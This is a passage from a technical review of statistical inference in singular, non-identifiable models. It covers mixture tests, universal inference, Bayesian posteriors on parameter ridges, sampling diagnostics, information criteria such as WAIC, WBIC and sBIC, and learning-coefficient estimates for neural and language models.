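C log[4v(1 − v)]

to the log-likelihood, where C is a positive constant. The penalty is zero when the groups have equal shares and tends to minus infinity as v approaches 0 or 1. The fitted model can then approach a single distribution only by bringing the components together, which removes most of the directions that make λ large. For components with one bounded parameter, the statistic is again zero half the time and chi-squared with one degree of freedom otherwise, so the cutoff is 2.71.

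The EM test of Jiahua Chen and Pengfei Li (2009) extends this idea to normal components with unknown variances. It starts from a few fixed shares, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, runs a small number of EM steps from each, and keeps the best penalised fit. A second penalty stops the variances from shrinking to zero. If the variances may differ, the means need no bounds and the statistic approaches a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a cutoff of 5.99 at the 5% level.

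These tests are less sensitive to small groups. With C = 1, a second group with a 1% share must add 6.5 to twice the log-likelihood to offset the first penalty. Another method would therefore be better for finding a rare contaminant.

*Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) develops a related test of m components against m + 1 for data with repeated observations of the same units. For each way of splitting one of the m components in two, the test uses the best fit near that split. It leaves out the case of an extra component with zero weight, because the Fisher information there is finite only under restrictions on the variances that are hard to justify. For normal distributions, for example, the information is infinite if the new component has more than twice the variance of the existing one.

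### The split likelihood-ratio test

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020) found a test that needs no limiting distribution at all. Their method, called universal inference, divides the data at random into D₀ and D₁. The analyst fits the larger model to D₁, which gives θ̂₁, and the smaller model to D₀, which gives θ̂₀. Both fits are then compared on D₀:

R = L(θ̂₁; D₀) / L(θ̂₀; D₀).

For a 5% test, the analyst rejects the smaller model if R exceeds 20.

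For the proof, suppose the smaller model is true, with parameter θ. Once D₁ is known, θ̂₁ is fixed, and the average of L(θ̂₁; D₀)/L(θ; D₀) over possible datasets D₀ is at most 1, because it is the integral of a probability density. Since θ̂₀ fits D₀ at least as well as θ does, the average of R is also at most 1. R is non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20. The proof doesn't require identifiability or an invertible Fisher information matrix, and it holds for any sample size.

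This guarantee comes with a loss of power. If it divides the data equally, the split test needs roughly three times as many observations as the classical test to detect, with 90% power at the 5% level, that a normal mean with known variance differs from zero. Shi and Drton also cite simulations in which the split test was highly conservative. But they prove that in the normal mixture with unbounded t, the smallest departure from the null hypothesis that the split test can detect shrinks at the rate √(log log n / n), the same rate as for the classical test. The split test may still need a larger departure at any given n.

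*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) describes a way to recover some of the power. The analyst draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects the smaller model if R exceeds 20U. The false-positive rate is still at most 5%, because the probability of rejection for a given R is R/20, capped at 1, and the average of R is at most 1. When R is 10, the original test never rejects the smaller model, but this one does half the time. But two analysts with the same data and the same split can reach opposite conclusions.

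One can also swap D₀ and D₁ and average the two ratios. This average still has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies this cross-fit version to economic models that do not always predict a single outcome, and the resulting test controls the false-positive rate in any finite sample.

*Universal Inference for model selection on networks* (2026) identifies a weakness of the split statistic in a simple test of a success probability. If D₁ contains no successes, the fitted probability is zero. A single success in D₀ then makes R zero, however strongly the data contradict the null hypothesis. With a true probability of 0.05 and 50 observations in each half, this happens in about 7% of samples. Because the guarantee holds for any estimate computed from D₁, the analyst can avoid the problem by setting the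 fitted probability slightly above zero.

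## What does non-identifiability do to Bayesian inference?

Bayesian analysts do not have to choose one point from a ridge of equally good parameters. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about the parameters before they see the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which expresses their beliefs afterwards. If the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is one, the posterior is proper too. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) concludes that Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable model is then always possible. Dennis Lindley had made a similar case in 1971, and on this view Bayesians need not worry about identifiability.

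The product model shows how far the argument goes. Let every input be 1, so that y = ab + ε, and give a and b independent standard normal priors. Suppose unlimited data show that ab = 2. For a given a, the values of b that put ab within a small distance δ of 2 fill an interval of width 2δ/|a|. Multiplying this width by the prior density at b = 2/a gives the posterior density of a, which is proportional to

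exp(−(a² + 4/a²)/2) / |a|.

This is a proper distribution with two peaks, near 1.25 and −1.25. Even with unlimited data, |a| has a median of 1.41 and a central 95% interval from 0.76 to 2.63. An analyst who instead sets the prior standard deviation of a to 10 gets a median of 4.47. No amount of data will make the two analysts agree on a, although they agree completely on ab.

The data do change beliefs about a. The prior density was highest at a = 0, but the posterior density there is zero. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) makes the general point that one can learn about a non-identifiable parameter because the prior links it to the identifiable ones. But what one learns depends on that link. A 95% posterior interval for a does not show that the prior determined its width. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with a different prior.

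The posterior may not exist if the prior is improper. If the priors on a and b are flat over the whole real line, the density along the ridge is 1/|a|, whose integral is infinite. *The Bayesian Way* gives the general condition that the posterior of the identifiable part and the prior of the remaining parameters given that part must both be proper.

### Why normal approximations fail on a ridge

In regular models, the prior's influence on the posterior fades as the number of observations n grows. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance G⁻¹/n, where G is the Fisher information matrix. A 95% posterior interval then contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The version in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) requires positive Fisher information,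 so it does not apply on a ridge, where G has no inverse.

*Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) shows both outcomes for linear state-space models like the compartmental ones. In the standard form, the freedom to change the hidden state's coordinates creates ridges, so the theorem cannot hold. It does hold in a canonical form, which removes that freedom.

The Laplace approximation applies the same idea to a finite sample. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the posterior's highest point, and takes the covariance from the curvature there. For the product model with plenty of data, one highest point is a = b = √2. The data provide no curvature in the direction (1, −1), so the common Gauss–Newton version of the approximation gives that direction the prior's variance of 1. But the ridge is a hyperbola, and a straight step of length t in this direction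 leaves it:

ab = (√2 + t/√2)(√2 − t/√2) = 2 − t²/2.

Samples from the approximation therefore have an average product of 1.5, and a step of length 2 gives a product of 0. More data do not correct this. If an optimiser had stopped at the equivalent point (1, 2), the average would have been 1.6. In *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2023) conclude that the Laplace approximation "is not appropriate" for neural networks because they are singular.

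Linearised Laplace is a cruder approximation but works better. It keeps the same normal distribution but also replaces the model with its first-order expansion in the parameters. In the example, a step along (1, −1) then has no effect on the prediction, so the error disappears. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why linearisation helps. The paper also proposes a method that keeps the original network. It takes many small random steps, recalculates after each step which directions change the predictions on the training data, and moves only in those directions. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step. The table gives test accuracy on three image datasets with ten classes each.

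| Method | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, original network | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% |
| Laplace, linearised network | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Many small steps, original network | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% |

On the first two datasets, ordinary Laplace did little better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior there to get meaningful samples. Their method takes longer to run. It also leaves out all directions that don't change the training predictions, some of which may change predictions on new inputs, as in collinear regression. It could therefore understate uncertainty far from the data. In their tests, however, it was better than both Laplace methods at recognising images from unfamiliar datasets.

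### Label switching in mixtures

Mixtures have a simpler problem even when they have the right number of components. If the prior is symmetric in the components, so is the posterior. Suppose 30% of a population is centred on 0 and 70% on 10, and let v be the first component's share and μ₁ and μ₂ the component means. The posterior gives equal probability to (v, μ₁, μ₂) = (0.3, 0, 10) and to the relabelled version (0.7, 10, 0). The posterior means of μ₁ and μ₂ are therefore both 5, though hardly anyone in the population is near 5, and the posterior mean of v is 0.5.

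Analysts usually estimate such means from samples drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC algorithm, or sampler, moves through the parameter space at random and spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Label switching occurs when the sampler jumps from one labelling to another. If the sampler never switches, the estimated means will be a sensible 0 and 10, but only because it has missed half of the posterior.

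One remedy is to require μ₁ < μ₂. This works well when the means are far apart, but it can create a gap where there is none. If two means have independent normal posteriors with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.1, sorting each pair of draws produces an average gap of 0.11. Sorting by the mean also fails when the groups differ only in variance. Another remedy is to relabel the draws after sampling, choosing for each draw the order that best matches the others. Matthew Stephens proposed an influential method of this kind in 2000. Analysts can also avoid the problem by reporting only quantities that don't depend on labels, such as the density of the mixture or the probability that two people belong to the same group.

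### When surplus components empty and when they merge

The posterior of an overfitted mixture also has ridges, because a surplus component can either be empty or share the weight of a true one. Relabelling does not remove these ridges. Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved that the prior on the weights determines which of the two outcomes occurs.

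That prior is usually a Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to

p₁^(α−1) p₂^(α−1) ⋯ p_k^(α−1),

where p₁ to p_k are the weights. With α = 1, every set of weights is equally likely. Smaller values of α favour weights near zero. Let d be the number of parameters in each component, not counting its weight. As the sample grows:

- If α < d/2, the surplus components empty. Their total weight falls at a rate of almost n^(−1/2).
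- If α > d/2, surplus components merge with true ones and keep a substantial share of the weight.

The threshold comes from comparing the prior probability near each part of the ridge. To be compatible with n observations, a nearly empty component must have a weight below about n^(−1/2), which has prior probability of about n^(−α/2). A merged component must lie within about n^(−1/4) of its partner in each of d dimensions, because the gap affects the distribution only through its square. This has prior probability of about n^(−d/4). A nearly empty component is therefore more probable than a merged one if α < d/2.

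For normal components with known variance, d = 1 and the threshold is ½. The uniform prior, α = 1, therefore makes surplus components merge. With α = 0.1 they empty instead, but only slowly as the number of observations grows. Ignoring constants, emptying is about 6 times as probable as merging with 10,000 observations and 16 times as probable with a million. Rousseau and Mengersen recommend small values of α because empty components are easier to interpret. When α equals d/2, they conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit.

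*A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) tests the case d = 1 by fitting two components to 1,000 observations from a single normal distribution, with α = 1 and α = 0.1. Each run starts from the configuration that the theorem rules out, and the new sampler reaches the predicted behaviour after a few iterations. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) finds that the theorem gives no guarantee for the Pitman–Yor multinomial process, an alternative prior on the weights.

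### Does a smooth prior favour smaller networks?

Amari and colleagues argued in their 2006 review that a smooth prior on a network's weights favours networks with fewer hidden units "with an infinitely large factor". A smaller network corresponds to infinitely many equivalent parameter values on the critical set, so the prior density becomes infinite if we treat those values as one point. They concluded that Bayesian methods avoid overfitting even when the network is very large.

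An infinite prior density at a point still gives that point zero probability, so the prior's effect depends on how much probability lies close enough to the point to be compatible with the data. In the product model, the smaller model is ab = 0, and standard normal priors on a and b give the product a density that grows like log(1/|ab|) near zero. About 10,000 observations determine ab to within 0.01. The prior probability that |ab| is below 0.01 is 3.6%, compared with 0.8% for a standard normal prior placed directly on the slope. The smaller model is therefore favoured by a factor of 4.6, which rises to only 6.4 with a million observations. In other models the factor can grow as a power of n that depends partly on the learning coefficient. If the true network is larger, the likelihood ratio against the smaller one grows exponentially in n and eventually exceeds any such factor.

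Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem supports part of the claim, because the fitted distribution approaches the simpler true one whether surplus components empty or merge. But a smooth prior does not always make the surplus components disappear. The uniform prior on the weights, for example, is smooth but empties them only if d is at least 3. With d = 1, an analyst who counts the components in use would find too many. The theorem also covers only mixtures, and Amari and colleagues say they know of no theory for choosing the prior in neural networks.

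### The posterior of a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a prior on every weight, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, begin with an extended product model in which M pairs of weights have to satisfy

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M = β.

With β = 2 and standard normal priors again, the posterior variance of each weight is 2.46 for one pair, and the correlation between a₁ and b₁ is 0.81. With ten pairs, the variance is 0.95, close to the prior's 1, and the correlation is 0.21. In a large network, each weight's posterior therefore looks almost the same as its prior, even though the data fix the sum exactly. Kobialka and colleagues found similar patterns in deeper networks, using up to 10 million samples from 10,000 separate chains.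 Weights in the middle layers had nearly normal distributions like the prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied the ridges in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When several fitted units represent one true unit, they can split its contribution in different proportions. Rügamer derived a Dirichlet distribution for these shares, with parameter (p + 1)/2 for p inputs, and samples matched it closely. With five inputs and two fitted units per true unit, each share lies between about 15% and 85% with 95% probability, however large the dataset.

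Rügamer also argues that a normal prior removes the freedom to rescale units, so the posterior of a network of exactly the right width shrinks to isolated points, one for each ordering of the units. The argument shows that the most probable weights are unique up to ordering, but not that the posterior shrinks to them. The product model has the same kind of prior and the same freedom to rescale, and its posterior remains spread along the ridge. In Rügamer's experiments the spread within one ordering did vanish, which one would expect only if the prior was narrow compared with the weights.

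These ridges can mislead methods that use the uncertainty of individual weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a way of learning tasks in sequence, protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Rügamer found that when a network with 20 units was fitted to data from a network with 5, redundancy inflated the estimated importance of the weights about sevenfold. Correcting for redundancy reduced the prediction error on the second task by about 0.125.

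### Sampling and convergence diagnostics

Ridges and copies slow a sampler in different ways. In the product model with 10,000 observations, the ridge is about 0.005 wide and more than 1 long. A sampler that takes random steps no larger than the width needs about (1/0.005)², or 40,000, steps to move along it. More data make the ridge narrower, so the sampler needs more steps. Gradient-based samplers move along the ridge faster, but they seldom move between copies. Rügamer found that chains from the No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used gradient-based method, changed the order of their units less than once on average.

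Non-identifiability undermines the usual test of convergence. Analysts run several chains from different starting points and compute R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value near 1 means the chains agree. If two chains for the earlier mixture with means 0 and 10 settle on opposite labellings, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 for μ₁, R-hat for μ₁ is about 71, even though both chains describe the same population. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) calls the unmodified R-hat meaningless for the weights of modern Bayesian networks.

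One alternative is to split each chain into pieces and compare the pieces, as *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) does with four pieces per chain. This detects a chain that is still drifting, but a chain stuck in one small region can pass. Rügamer instead subtracts the between-chain variation that redundant units are expected to cause. Holding some layers fixed may also help. In *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks for materials* (2025), where only some of the weights are random, 95% to 99% of the random weights had R-hat values between 1.0 and 1.1. This is probably because a fixed layer prevents the units next to it from swapping places.

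The most direct solution is to check quantities that are the same in every copy of a network. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) compares four chains per sampler on the estimated noise level and the test error. For a medium-sized network, the ZigZag sampler's chains agreed, with R-hat at most 1.04, but they moved slowly and carried only as much information as 70 to 170 independent draws. The Boomerang samplers' chains stayed near their starting points and underestimated the noise. Relabelling cannot explain that disagreement, because every copy of a network has the same noise level.

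### Variational approximations

Sampling from the posterior takes a lot of computation, so many practitioners use variational inference to find the simple distribution closest to it. That distribution is often a single normal, which can end up between two of the posterior's peaks, although practitioners usually expect it to settle on one. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) tested this on two equal normal peaks with standard deviation 1. The approximation settled halfway between the peaks when they were less than about 5 apart.

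The midpoint between two copies of a network is usually a worse network. For example, the one-unit tanh network has copies (w, v) and (−w, −v), and their midpoint always outputs zero. Gelberg and colleagues prove that a wide network with one hidden layer has copies that lie close together, because some pairs among its many units will be nearly alike and swapping them hardly changes the weights. The problem therefore probably grows with width. To address it, they average the approximation over all orders of the units, using a modified training objective that estimates the effect of this averaging without listing every order. The modified objective gave better predictions in their experiments.

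Many variational methods also treat the weights as independent. In the model with ten pairs, independent weights with the correct means of zero and variances of 0.95 would give the sum a mean of 0 and a variance of about 9, whereas the true posterior fixes the sum at 2. The information about the sum is in the dependence among the weights, most of which is too weak to notice in any one pair. Kobialka and colleagues found that sampling preserved such dependence in a large network.

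### Why predictions can mix when weights do not

A sampler mixes well for a quantity if it soon visits all the quantity's plausible values in the right proportions. A chain that never leaves one copy can still mix well for predictions, because the other copies contain the same functions with the same probabilities. Slow movement along a ridge doesn't harm predictions either, since the function doesn't change there. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the network's outputs mixed reasonably well and its weights less well, and that adjustments which improved the weights' diagnostics made no appreciable difference to predictions.

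Good predictions can thus require far fewer chains than there are copies. Kobialka and colleagues found that predictive quality stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains for both a fully connected and a convolutional network. They take this as evidence that sampling is practical for such networks. The result is weaker evidence that the chains covered the whole posterior, because chains initialized in similar ways could all miss the same region.

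The benefits of sampling also vary. Rügamer compared it with an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks. With 64 observations and the correct width of 5 units, sampling had a test error of 0.220, compared with 0.281 for the ensemble. With 64 observations and 40 units, sampling did worse, with an error of 0.299 compared with 0.258. With 2,048 observations and 40 units, both methods had an error of 0.204.

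This reassurance holds only if the unvisited regions are copies of the visited ones. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) found posterior distributions over predictions with several distinct peaks, which symmetry cannot produce. A chain that stays at one of these peaks will give overconfident predictions, even if its own diagnostics look good.

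## How should model size be chosen when parameters are not identifiable?

Analysts who compare several mixtures or networks of different sizes usually give each model a score. To offset the closer fit of larger models, the score subtracts something for size. The two best-known scores are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = log L(θ̂) − d,

BIC = log L(θ̂) − (d/2) log n.

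Here L(θ̂) is the likelihood at the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The analyst picks the model with the highest score, or the lowest if both formulas are multiplied by −2, as in many textbooks. With 1,000 observations, AIC subtracts 1 for each parameter and BIC subtracts 3.45.

### Where AIC and BIC need an inverse

AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data. In a regular model, the MLE's errors have covariance G⁻¹/n, where G is the Fisher information matrix, so the divergence between the true and fitted distributions averages

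½ trace(G G⁻¹)/n = d/(2n).

The fitted model fits the training sample better than the true distribution does, by the same amount. Over n observations, the log-likelihood therefore overstates the model's performance on new data by d, so AIC subtracts d. The derivation obtains d as the trace of G G⁻¹, so it fails if G has no inverse.

Amari and colleagues credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui with first noticing the problem, in 1993. They used AIC to choose the size of neural networks, found that it worked badly, and traced the failure to the networks' singular structure. AIC's penalty can be too large or too small. In the 101-parameter cone model, the correct penalty at the apex is about 59, so AIC subtracts too much. In a tanh network with unbounded weights and two surplus units, the gain in log-likelihood grows at least in proportion to log n, so it eventually exceeds AIC's fixed penalty, and AIC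 then favours a network that is too large.

BIC approximates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior φ:

Z = ∫ L(θ)φ(θ) dθ.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, summarise the usual derivation, which uses the Laplace approximation to replace the integrand with a Gaussian curve centred on θ̂:

Z ≈ L(θ̂)φ(θ̂)(2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det G).

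Taking logarithms gives BIC plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. If G is singular, its determinant is zero and the approximation is infinite.

Drton and Plummer ran simulations with a three-parameter mixture of two normal distributions with known variance. When the data came from two well-separated components, the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the log-likelihood of the truth, fell by 1.49 for each unit of log n, close to the 1.5 that BIC predicts. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it fell by only 0.81, so BIC's penalty was nearly twice as large as it should have been.

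### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, found the formula that replaces BIC's. If θ₀ gives the true distribution, then

−log Z = −log L(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The number λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. (This λ is unrelated to the likelihood-ratio statistic, which statisticians also call λ.) The theorem requires, among other things, that the log-likelihood ratio can be expanded as a power series in the parameters, and that the parameter space, or at least the set of parameters that give the true distribution, is compact.

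The learning coefficient describes how quickly the set of nearly perfect parameters shrinks as the standard for "nearly perfect" rises. Let K(θ) be the divergence from the true distribution to P_θ, and let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(θ) is below ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Parameters with K(θ) far above 1/n fit n observations so much worse than the truth that they add almost nothing to the marginal likelihood Z. Z is therefore roughly L(θ₀) times V(1/n), and taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula.

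In a regular model, the parameters with K(θ) < ε fill an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to BIC. In a singular model with a smooth, positive prior, λ is at most d/2.

When K is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, the directions' contributions to λ add up. A direction contributes ½ if K rises as the square of the distance, ¼ if K rises as the fourth power, and nothing if K does not rise. This explains the second simulation. When the true distribution is a single normal, the overall mean of the mixture contributes ½, the gap between the components contributes ¼ because it acts only through its square, and the weight contributes nothing. The theoretical λ is therefore 0.75, close to the simulated 0.81.

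Most singular models do not separate so neatly. For these, Watanabe used resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees coordinates g₁, …, g_d in which K is, up to a positive factor, a product of even powers gᵢ^(2kᵢ). Changing coordinates also multiplies the volume element by a product of powers gᵢ^(hᵢ). As Shirodkar sets out, λ is then the smallest value of

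(hᵢ + 1) / (2kᵢ),

and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The regular case K = v² + w² shows how this works. Substituting w = vs gives K = v²(1 + s²), and the area element dv dw becomes |v| dv ds. The exponents for v are k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 2/2 = 1, which is d/2 as it should be. Suitable coordinates always exist, but nobody has a practical way to find them for a typical large network.

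### A one-unit network

The one-unit network y = v tanh(wx) + ε has a single input x. If the true output is zero apart from the noise, the divergence is ½v²E[tanh²(wx)], which behaves like v²w² near the origin. This is already a product of even powers, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both v and w. Each coordinate gives ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

We can also calculate the volume directly. The parameters with |vw| < δ fill a cross-shaped region of area 4δ(1 + log 1/δ) in the square where v and w lie between −1 and 1. For δ = 0.01, that is 5.6% of the square. The corresponding region for K = v² + w² is a disc of radius 0.01, which covers only 0.008% of the square.

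With 1,000 observations, Watanabe's penalty is

½ log 1,000 − log log 1,000 = 3.45 − 1.93 ≈ 1.5,

whereas BIC's is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Apart from the bounded terms, BIC therefore underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 220. With a million observations the penalties are 4.3 and 13.8.

Both penalties correctly favour a model with no hidden unit here. BIC's excess penalty does harm when the signal is real but weak, because BIC then needs a larger sample to favour the unit.

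### Why Bayesian prediction error depends on λ

The learning coefficient also determines how well Bayesian predictions generalise. Write Zₙ for the marginal likelihood of n observations. By the rules of conditional probability, the Bayesian prediction assigns the next observation a probability of Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ. Its average log loss is therefore the average increase in −log Z from one more observation. Apart from the loss that even the true distribution would incur, this increase is

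λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n.

This argument is only a sketch, because the bounded term could also change between n and n + 1, but Watanabe proved the result. A regular model with d parameters has an error of d/(2n), which is 0.001 for two parameters and 1,000 observations. For the one-unit network with the same number of observations, λ/n is 0.0005, and the multiplicity reduces the error by about 0.00014 more.

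The formula applies to predictions averaged over the posterior. Predictions from a single MLE can have a much larger error in the same model, since the MLE may be the extreme parameter value that best fits the noise.

### WAIC

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), published in 2010, estimates this prediction error without λ. The analyst draws samples from the posterior and computes

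WAIC = Σ log E[p(xᵢ | θ)] − Σ Var[log p(xᵢ | θ)],

where the averages and variances are over the posterior. The first sum measures the fit to the sample, and the sum of variances corrects for overfitting. In a regular model the variances add up to about d, so WAIC agrees with AIC in large samples. In the product model y = abx + ε with a true product of 2, they add up to about 1, because only ab affects the likelihood. AIC would subtract 2.

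WAIC assumes that the observations are independent and that the sampler has explored every region that matters for prediction. It is asymptotically equivalent to Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry reported in 2017 that an efficient approximation to this cross-validation was more robust than WAIC when the prior was weak or a few observations had a large influence.

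### WBIC

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which Watanabe published in 2013, estimates −log Z. It uses a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power β. Let Z(β) be the corresponding marginal likelihood. The derivative of −log Z(β) with respect to β is the average of −log L(θ) over the tempered posterior. Integrating this average from β = 0 to β = 1 gives −log Z, so by the mean value theorem the average equals −log Z at some β between 0 and 1.

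Watanabe proved that this β is approximately 1/log n, and WBIC is the average at that value. At power β, the average of −log L(θ) exceeds −log L(θ₀) by about λ/β, or λ log n when β = 1/log n. WBIC therefore includes the right penalty even if the analyst does not know λ, but it requires a sampler that works well at this β.

### The singular BIC

Even when mathematicians have calculated λ for a family of models, an analyst cannot put it straight into Watanabe's formula, because λ depends on the true distribution. For the two-component mixture, λ is 0.75 if the true distribution has one component and 1.5 if it has two, and the number of components is what the analyst wants to find out.

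Drton and Plummer's singular BIC (sBIC) averages over the possibilities. For model i and each smaller or equal model j that might contain the truth, they compute

L′ᵢⱼ = L(θ̂ᵢ)(log n)^(mᵢⱼ−1) / n^(λᵢⱼ),

where λᵢⱼ is the learning coefficient of model i when the truth is a typical member of model j. The approximate marginal likelihood of model i is a weighted average of these values. The weights are the approximate marginal likelihoods of the models j, including model i itself, so the definition is a system of equations. It has exactly one positive solution. The analyst starts with the smallest model, whose score is its ordinary BIC, and then solves one quadratic equation for each larger model.

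When the choice is between one component and two, with 1,000 observations, the equations can be solved by hand. BIC selects the second component if it raises the log-likelihood by more than log 1,000, or 6.9. The threshold for sBIC is 2.4. It would be 1.7 if the analyst knew that the true model had one component and used λ = 0.75.

Drton and Plummer tested the criteria on reduced-rank regression, which is the product model with matrices in place of a and b. They used each criterion to estimate the rank of a coefficient matrix for 15 inputs and 10 outputs, whose true rank was 5. With 300 observations, sBIC chose the correct rank in the vast majority of 200 simulations, whereas BIC chose 3 or 4 in almost all of them. With 1,000 observations, each criterion was wrong only twice. WBIC's estimates varied more, but Drton and Plummer used default priors for it and expected that tuning them would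 help.

They also analyzed 143 observations of six exchange rates. Full Bayesian calculations had given the model with two underlying factors a probability of 0.88 under one prior and 0.98 under another. BIC gave this model too high a probability, and sBIC came closer to the Bayesian results.

Under its assumptions, sBIC selects the smallest correct model with probability tending to one as n grows. BIC does the same in many singular problems, so it is weak mainly at moderate sample sizes. The assumptions exclude normal mixtures with unbounded means, where the likelihood ratio can diverge. sBIC also requires the analyst to know the learning coefficients, or at least bounds on them, for every pair of models. In mixtures whose components have several parameters, the coefficients also depend on the prior for the weights, as Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem would suggest.

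### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody has calculated λ for a modern language model. Edmund Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient (LLC), which applies the volume law only to parameters near a local minimum θ*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not change the LLC. They can change the curvature of the loss.

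Their estimator rearranges the relation behind WBIC. Let ℓ(θ) be the average loss per observation. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(θ)] − ℓ(θ*)),

where E denotes an average over parameters drawn with a density proportional to

exp(−nβℓ(θ) − (γ/2)|θ − θ*|²).

The constant γ sets how strongly the second term holds the draws near θ*. The draws usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch of data and adds random noise.

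Researchers can check the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose learning coefficients are known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers on such networks, with up to about 100 million parameters. All five could estimate the coefficients with almost no average error at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed numerically at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks more accurately, but they still overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate solutions.

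Theory does not yet explain this success. The usual proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so even with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the weights.

### Estimates for language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The estimates were in the hundreds, whereas a regular model with 6.9 billion parameters would have an LLC of 3.45 billion. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end processor.

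They then compared the estimates with how far quantization, which restricts every weight to a limited number of values, can compress each model. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² values of about 0.98 after they excluded some checkpoints from the fits.

The result supports the ranking of the estimates more than their size. According to the paper's theory, keeping the loss increase below ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, this is 0.00000007 bits, although storing even the sign of a weight takes one bit. The formula also makes the logarithm of the number of values a weight can take linear in λ, whereas the lines were fitted to the number itself. The λ estimates and the number of values both mostly rose during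 training, so a correlation between them is less surprising than the R² suggests.

Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistically small estimates as a problem, along with the estimates' dependence on β, which should cancel out in theory. The only value of β with theoretical support, 1/log n, did not give stable estimates for their models. They therefore keep the settings fixed and compare checkpoints of one model, assuming that the resulting bias affects all of them similarly.

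### How far the sampler moves

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the standard settings in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They ran SGLD on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and some of its components at four checkpoints, which gave 24 cases with two chains each. The data were strings of nested brackets, and the model had to predict the closing bracket. The table shows how far the weights moved, as a multiple of their typical size, and how many chains ended where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged.

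| Localisation γ | Step size | Median movement | Chains that preserved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 |

A learning coefficient cannot be negative, but with γ = 100, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative in every setting, and the median was −172 at the smaller step size. With γ large enough to preserve predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the draws, so the chains explored only the Gaussian distribution around θ*.

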